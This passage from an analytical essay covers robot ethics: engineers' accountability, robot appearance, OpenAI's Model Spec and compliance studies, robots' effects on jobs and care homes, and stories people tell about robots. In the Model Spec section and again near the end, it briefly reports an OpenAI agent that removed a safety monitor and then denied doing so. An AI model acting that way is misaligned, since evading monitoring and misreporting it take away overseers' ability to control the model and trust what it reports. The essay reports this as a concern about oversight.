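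### Freedom as the absence of domination

Rochel and Evéquoz use an idea from the political philosopher Philip Pettit to explain why engineers owe anyone a justification. Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. For him, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's life, meaning that nothing forces it to take the other's interests into account, even if it never interferes. A slave with a kind master may never be beaten but is still unfree, because being spared depends entirely on the master's mood.

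Engineers can be in a similar position of power. The designers of a spam filter may choose well, but its users remain at their mercy if nobody can make the designers consider users' interests. Requiring engineers to justify their choices is meant to reduce this power. Rochel and Evéquoz expect engineers to be able to defend every decision in terms that other members of the community would understand, though not to write each defence down. They call this responsibility as accountability. They add responsibility as a virtue, meaning a habit of care for others, and keep the ordinary responsibility that leads to blame or liability for mistakes.

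Domination can also arise between engineers and the people they work with. A project leader who cannot check an engineer's work depends on the engineer to be honest about its limits, and the engineer may depend on an employer who assigns projects the engineer cannot endorse. Rochel and Evéquoz compare engineers to doctors, who have power over patients but are subject to the power of hospitals. They suggest professional codes that would protect the public and the engineers. They also favour diverse teams, because people with the same background feel less pressure to explain their assumptions.

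Rochel and Evéquoz explain well why good intentions are not enough, but by their own standard their practical advice is rather weak. They mostly recommend that engineers document their choices and talk to the project leader, and neither gives any power to the people the system affects. Someone whose job application ends up in a spam folder will never see the documentation. Pettit's idea requires a mechanism that such a person, or somebody acting for them, could use to challenge the decision. Rochel and Evéquoz mention independent review and auditable processes as examples from a professional association but do not develop them.

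### What a robot looks like

The choice of a robot's physical form reflects values, and everybody can see the result. In the SATW factsheet, Rochel notes that robots, unlike digital systems, must be given a physical form, and he connects the choice of form with trust. People like to deal with things that they recognise and that seem to fit the setting. An unusual mixture of human and machine features, such as lifelike skin on a face that moves too slowly, can make them uneasy.

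Designers can avoid this unease by making the robot more convincing, but then they may deceive people. Rochel asks whether anyone should build a robot that resembles a human or an animal in order to mislead its users. He is cautious and thinks people need clear information about who or what they are interacting with.

Disclosure can correct false beliefs about a robot, but a lifelike appearance has other effects. Someone who knows that a robot seal is a machine may still feel bad about leaving it in a cupboard, and a company could use that feeling to sell a subscription. A resident with dementia may read the label and forget it a minute later. In such cases the team would have to change the design. Lenzen's worry about artificial morality is similar, because a robot that talks convincingly about right and wrong can mislead people about what it is as easily as one with a human face.

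A robot's appearance also spreads ideas about people. Rochel's bluntest example is the sex robot, which usually has large breasts, narrow hips and a childlike face. He asks whether a robot should have a recognisable gender or be as neutral as possible. He also reports that some critics see robotics as a chance to experiment with a more fluid idea of gender. He does not choose between these options. His principle that technology is never neutral applies here too, because a team that gives its robot a genderless voice has also made a choice about gender and should be able to explain it.

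### A test case: OpenAI's Model Spec

Since the debate, AI companies have started to do on a large scale what Rochel asked for. Since 2024, OpenAI has published a Model Spec that describes how it wants its language models to behave. Lenzen had this kind of system in mind when she doubted that machines could learn morality, though these models are not robots by Rochel's definition.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives reasons similar to Rochel's for writing the principles down. It argues that a public text helps people tell whether a behaviour is intended or a mistake, and that more intelligent models would still need one because being "helpful and safe" involves "inherently value-laden decision-making". The Spec contains a few hard rules, mostly prohibitions, that nobody outside OpenAI can override, and a larger number of defaults that developers and users can change.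 OpenAI also states that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. In Rochel's terms, the company wants its models to be autonomous in the engineer's sense but not in the ethicist's.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

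Lenzen could take this as an admission that rules cannot cover every case. The revised text also has a passage on her Midas problem, which *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. A model that takes instructions too literally fails in cases nobody foresaw, while one that privately decides what people "really" want takes the decision away from them. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that the user could regret it, but should not treat that prediction as the user's decision. But Lenzen would keep machines out of situations that call for judgement, while OpenAI is trying to train its models to exercise it.

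Mowshowitz thinks the new Spec is similar to the old one in practice. It still consists of principles and rules of action, while the constitution that the rival company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models emphasises character and virtue. Virtue ethics is a third general approach, which Rochel does not mention in his examples. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases.

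### Do the models follow the principles?

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against published principles. They split OpenAI's Model Spec into 46 statements and used a language model to write 20 test prompts for each. Another model then judged whether each answer complied. When a company's own model was the judge, Anthropic's models complied with their own company's principles about 82% of the time, OpenAI's about 76%, and Google's 64%.

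The rules themselves caused some of the failures. Under one statement in OpenAI's Spec, models were supposed to help prevent imminent harm, but also to admit their lack of expertise and give only generic advice. Several models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked them down. Ahmed and colleagues point out that CPR would have prevented harm, so the models served the rule's purpose even though they broke its wording. This supports Lenzen's view that morality is hard to put into rules. It also shows the value of Rochel's documentation, because outsiders could find the badly worded rule only after OpenAI had published it.

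*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found more such flaws by looking for scenarios in which five OpenAI models gave very different answers. The models broke the Spec 4.6 times as often in these scenarios as in randomly chosen ones, and closer analysis showed that some of its principles contradicted each other or could be read in several ways.

Newer models do better. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports OpenAI's own test of 596 prompts, in which compliance rose from 72% for the older GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%, so progress had levelled off. The test used short, everyday requests without tricks and did not cover agents that carry out tasks. The scores also give every failure the same weight. In one prompt, a user asks for three haiku after a developer has told the model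 to reply only with a single haiku, and writing three counts as much as any other failure.

These results are better than Lenzen's description of learned morality would suggest, at least for ordinary requests. They offer less support for Rochel's hope that documented rules will make behaviour predictable. Developers train a system towards a written rule, but OpenAI acknowledges that a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. Constantin reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that, a week before the October revision, the company said one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

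The technical part of Rochel's challenge therefore remains unsolved even for software that receives its instructions in words. The robot guarding the road has a harder task, because it has to work out from a camera image who is in the house before it can apply any rule about civilians.

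## How do robots change work, care and ideas about people?

A robot can follow every rule its makers gave it and still put someone out of work or leave a patient with nobody to talk to. Rochel discusses these effects under the theme of social justice, and he considers the effect on the labour market one of the most important.

### Which jobs do robots threaten?

In the SATW factsheet, Rochel writes that robots free people from dangerous, repetitive or stupid tasks, while critics denounce them for destroying jobs. The hope of relieving people of such work is an old one in robotics, and *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026) treats it as a key motivation for the field. Drawing on economists' models, Rochel says that the most vulnerable sectors have processes that can be planned and repeated, with little human interaction, and that the least qualified industrial workers are most at risk. He adds that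 this applies to robots, not AI. A program that drafts letters, for example, competes with office staff rather than assembly-line workers.

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo tested the claim about job losses. They combined robot numbers for 19 industries from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot industry's trade association, with data on employment and wages in 722 American commuting zones, which are roughly metropolitan areas. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries, so an area with many car workers counted as highly exposed when carmakers in general were adding robots.

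Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. MIT News' *How many jobs do robots really replace* puts the loss at 6.6 jobs per robot in the area itself and 3.3 in the country as a whole, because cheaper goods help people elsewhere. The most exposed areas had followed similar trends to other areas before 1990, and Acemoglu and Restrepo found no sign that trade policy explained the losses, so the robots probably caused them. Acemoglu says the burden falls on low-skilled and "especially middle-skill workers", so Rochel's description of the affected workers is a little too narrow.

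The American result does not hold everywhere. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites an estimate that each additional robot displaced about two manufacturing jobs without reducing total local employment, because service firms hired more people. Much of the change came from fewer young people entering manufacturing, and less from dismissals. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) reports the same pattern for Germany, where jobs in business services made up for those lost in factories.

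Newer data support Rochel's view of who is exposed. *How exposed is work to robotics* (2026) scores American occupations by their exposure to robotics, in standard deviations from the average. The score falls from 0.85 in the group of jobs that require the least education to -1.22 in the group that requires the most. The difference by pay is smaller, from 0.23 in the worst-paid group to -0.65 in the best-paid. The difference by creativity is the largest, from 1.29 in the least creative group to -1.07 in the most creative. A high score doesn't mean that anyone has lost a job, so the scores can help identify where to look for losses but can't predict their size. The scores also cover only robots, and *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) suggests that AI may affect wages and unemployment differently.

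Robots may not relieve people of dangerous work as much as promised. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* cites research by Umblijs and Østbakken (2025), who found that adopting robots in Norwegian manufacturing increased doctor-certified sick leave. Routine workers had more muscle and joint complaints, and maintenance technicians had more injuries. One possible reason is that the workers who remain on the production line repeat the few movements the robot can't do, at the robot's pace.

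These effects matter more as the number of robots grows. Factories now use five million robots, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Firms installed over 600,000 in 2025, 354,000 of them in China. The estimate of 3.3 lost jobs per robot shouldn't be applied to all five million, because it comes from one country and an earlier generation of machines.

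### Working around a machine that cannot improvise

Rochel's less familiar argument is that robots also affect people who keep their jobs. Those who work beside a robot will see their job descriptions change, and the robot alters how colleagues deal with each other. He explains that a robot cannot improvise, so people have to give it a structured setting and measurable tasks. This structure then shapes how the staff and the institution behave.

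The linen robot on the hospital ward shows how this might happen. A human porter who sees that a patient has fallen asleep can leave the sheets outside and come back later. The robot needs a marked parking bay, clear corridors, bags of a standard size and fixed delivery times. Nurses have to stop leaving drip stands against the wall, and they have to enter a request if they want sheets early. They now follow these rules all day, though nobody wrote the rules to manage nurses. If the robot logs each delivery, managers can also see which ward is slow to unload.

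Some of this may be an improvement, because a clear corridor is also safer for a patient with a walking frame. But something is lost when the valuable part of the job was departing from the routine, as when the porter let the patient sleep.

Real care homes have developed similar routines. Perruchoud, Banwell and colleagues (2023), in *Social robots in care homes in French-speaking Switzerland*, interviewed staff at seven homes, most of which used animal robots such as Paro, a furry seal with sensors. One team drew up its own procedure, which it called the "Paro attitude". Carers take the seal out of its box and switch it on with some ceremony, stay with the resident, and announce the seal's goodbye before leaving. Sessions last 10 to 30 minutes because residents may tire after that. The procedure protects both the residents and an expensive, fragile machine. TA-SWISS recommends considering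 employees' views when defining a robot's tasks.

Hospitals may not have to adapt as much to better robots. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) describes humanoid robots as promising where work requires flexibility, typically in spaces designed for people. For example, a robot that can step around a drip stand doesn't need an empty corridor. But Rochel also wants people to be able to predict and explain what robots do, and a robot is easier to predict in orderly surroundings. A hospital that followed his safety advice would therefore have a reason to keep the parking bays and fixed times that worry him.

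### Preparing for the change

Rochel sees the question of jobs as part of a broader one about how employment, work, income and social recognition fit together. Someone who loses a job may lose all of these at once, but unemployment benefit replaces only the income. He proposes three responses and notes that some are already partly in place.

Rochel thinks people should adapt the way they train throughout their lives. He also thinks society should have a social policy ready to cushion the shock for those directly affected when technology changes a sector quickly and deeply. He calls this a responsible transition, in which people treat technological change as permanent and don't wait for a catastrophe to begin before they act. He also wants a public discussion about which areas should stay free of robots.

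The American study gives a good reason for the social policy. The losses were concentrated in places like Detroit, Lansing and Saginaw, while people all over the country benefited from cheaper goods. Those who gain could therefore help those who lose, but they are unlikely to do so unless a government arranges it.

The training proposal is harder to carry out because fewer young people are entering manufacturing. If factories adjust by hiring fewer beginners, the person who loses out may be an 18-year-old who never gets an apprenticeship, and redundancy plans don't cover people the firm never employed. Retraining also has limits for older workers. A 55-year-old machine operator can learn to program the robot, but a plant that has replaced twelve operators needs fewer programmers than that.

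Rochel does not settle the politically difficult questions of which taxes or benefits to use and at what threshold society should step in. Permanent preparation also costs money, even in years without a shock. But a hospital that followed his principle would at least work out what its porters could do next before it ordered the linen robots.

### Where should a human do the job?

In the July 2022 interview that Avis d'expert‧e‧s lists, Rochel spoke of keeping machines out of certain places, but in the factsheet he speaks of situations in life where people should preserve contact with another human. Situations are a better basis for limits because a robot's effect can vary within one place. In a nursing home, a robot working in the laundry at night replaces no conversation, but a robot at a deathbed might.

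The factsheet contains no criterion for identifying these situations. The French psychiatrist Serge Tisseron had already offered one in *Le robot doit rester un outil comme un autre* (2018), an opinion piece for *Le Temps*. He argued that robots should replace humans only in tasks that don't involve dealing with other people, such as dangerous, dirty and repetitive ones. Where the work involves a relationship, the robot should help the professional do it better. Tisseron would therefore allow robots in care, as long as they don't replace the carer. One of his fears is that people will come to prefer predictable robots to unpredictable humans, and then expect humans to be as available and reliable as machines.

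Tisseron's rule is easy to apply but too broad. TA-SWISS reports that some older people get on better with a robot than with human help because its slow movements suit their own pace. Some also like that a machine cannot look at them with prejudice. A man who is ashamed of needing help in the bathroom might prefer a robot for this, although few care tasks are more intimate.

A better test is what the other person's presence contributes. When a doctor tells a woman that her husband has died, she needs someone who understands what the news means, and a machine that recited the same words perfectly would not give her that. A delivery of clean sheets doesn't need a human presence. For the many tasks in between, like the medicine round in a nursing home, it matters whether the patient wants a human and can get one by asking. A resident who has to accept the robot depends entirely on the home's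 goodwill, which is the kind of dependence Rochel and Evéquoz object to when they write about engineers.

Asking people with dementia about a robot is difficult, so Perruchoud and colleagues recommend that staff watch them for signs of comfort or withdrawal and reassess the robot's use each time. They would also let carers refuse to use one.

The case for robots in care rests largely on staff shortages and loneliness. Goldstein and Villaverde Naveira argue the two sides in *Briser la solitude*. Alexandra Villaverde Naveira, a designer and research assistant at Geneva's university hospitals, points out that home carers are short of time. A social robot can keep a patient company, give reminders about medicines and call for help after a fall, without getting tired. Joël Goldstein, who directs the Geneva branch of the old-age organisation Pro Senectute and used to run a care home, accepts robots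 as support for staff but thinks no robot can end a person's loneliness. Both could be right about different tasks, since a robot can detect a fall without being a friend to the patient.

Research on Paro, a robot seal, is fairly encouraging. According to TA-SWISS's summary of studies, the seal reduces depressive symptoms, agitation and anxiety, so patients need less medication, and it can encourage them to talk to others. However, some residents felt that staff who gave them what looked like a toy were not taking them seriously. Others with dementia became more depressed again when staff took the seal away. TA-SWISS also points out that the alternative to the robot may be sedation, which few people would prefer.

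The carers whom Perruchoud and colleagues interviewed reported similar benefits. One described residents who stop crying and talk to the robot cat. Another said that residents receive care and attention all day but can rarely give anything, and that stroking the cat lets them do so. The researchers spoke to staff already using the robots and not to the residents, which weakens this evidence. It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the seal and how much from the carer who sits beside the resident for half an hour. To find out, researchers would have to give a comparison group the same half hour with a carer and an ordinary soft toy.

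If the carer has to stay, Paro does little about staff shortages. In 2022 TA-SWISS judged that robots were still expensive and took more time to supervise than they saved. The IFR (2026) reports that sales of professional service robots rose by 24% in 2025 to almost 250,000, but the largest group, 117,000, was for transport and logistics. The shortage is therefore a stronger argument for the linen robot than for the artificial companion, because the linen robot could give a nurse time to sit down with somebody.

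The home might use the time saved to cut a nursing job, and a ban on robots at the bedside would not prevent that. A rule guaranteeing every resident some human company each day would more directly protect what Rochel cares about.

### Three stories about robots

Arguments about jobs and care also depend on the broader stories people tell about robots. Rochel identifies three that shape much of the debate.

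One question is whether robots and humans compete or cooperate. In science fiction, competition eventually leads to robots that threaten to subjugate humans. If they cooperate, the robot is a sophisticated tool that people use for their own goals. A government that sees robots as rivals is more likely to tax them or protect existing jobs, while one that sees them as helpers may subsidise them and pay for training.

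Describing robots as allies and describing them as competitors both serve some people's interests. The IFR, whose members sell robots, calls them "allies" in dealing with labour shortages. A company can truthfully say that it hired people after buying robots and still mislead the public, because its competitors may have cut jobs as a result. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* cites evidence from France and Spain that firms with robots expand at their competitors' expense. Politicians can use the story of competition, because blaming robots for a factory closure lets them avoid discussing the owners' decisions.

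Presenting robots as a new kind of person can also be profitable. At an investment conference in 2017, Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot made in Hong Kong. TA-SWISS notes that robots that simulate emotions help suppliers keep customers, because people become attached to the robots.

Rochel also discusses what makes humans special. People long believed that only humans could master chess and go, which combine creativity, ingenuity and tactical sense, until machines won at both. Rochel asks whether people should keep looking for something that distinguishes them or accept that they are living beings like any others. Searching for such a distinction is a risky basis for policy. A school that trains pupils only in what machines can't yet do will have to keep changing its syllabus, which benefits whoever sells the latest courses in "human skills". The companies whose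 machines win the games also benefit, because each victory advertises their technology.

Rochel observes that giving up the search for a uniquely human trait would also change how people think about animals. If cleverness no longer sets humans apart, it becomes harder to justify treating animals badly because they are less clever. The case for human contact would survive, because it doesn't depend on people having a skill that machines lack. A daughter's visit to a nursing home is valuable even if a machine could hold a better conversation.

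People often present robots as the high point of a hard-working society devoted to productivity, because they work without rest. In the remaining story, Rochel imagines grandchildren who work four hours a week in a largely robotised society and asks what would give their lives meaning. If the answer is still a job, governments should share out the work that is left. If it is something else, they could separate income from employment and give more recognition to unpaid activities such as caring for a relative.

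The four-hour week that Rochel asks his readers to imagine also depends on who owns the robots. Owners can work less and live on what the robots produce, but everyone else needs a share of that output to do the same. In the American areas that Acemoglu and Restrepo studied, robots reduced employment and wages.

### Is a robot just a tool?

Rochel himself prefers cooperation, with the robot as a tool that serves humans. This fits his view of responsibility, because a company that calls its robot a tool can hardly blame the robot for an accident. Tisseron similarly worries that a machine's apparent autonomy will make users forget the programmer behind it, and that they will trust it with more and more information that companies then use for profit.

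But the word "tool" can also make a machine sound safer than it is. A hammer does nothing until someone picks it up, and it does not interfere with the person holding it. The OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so was a tool in Rochel's sense, since people had built it to serve their purposes, but they did not control it as they would a hammer. Even the IFR, which has good reason to reassure people about robots, warns that AI-driven autonomy makes testing and human oversight "more complex—but also more necessary". A factory manager therefore can't assume that somebody is in control of a machine because it is called a tool, though the IFR is not predicting that robots will escape human control.

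Rochel could reply that he is saying what robots ought to be, and that designers have to make it true by limiting what robots can do. This is reasonable, but his canvas covers only whether a company presents its robot as a tool, which a company can do in a brochure before anyone checks that staff can stop the machine. Tisseron avoids this problem by adding the technical conditions that machines remind users of their limits and be easy to switch off. On the hospital ward, a nurse could then stop the linen robot in the middle of the corridor and be sure it stayed there.
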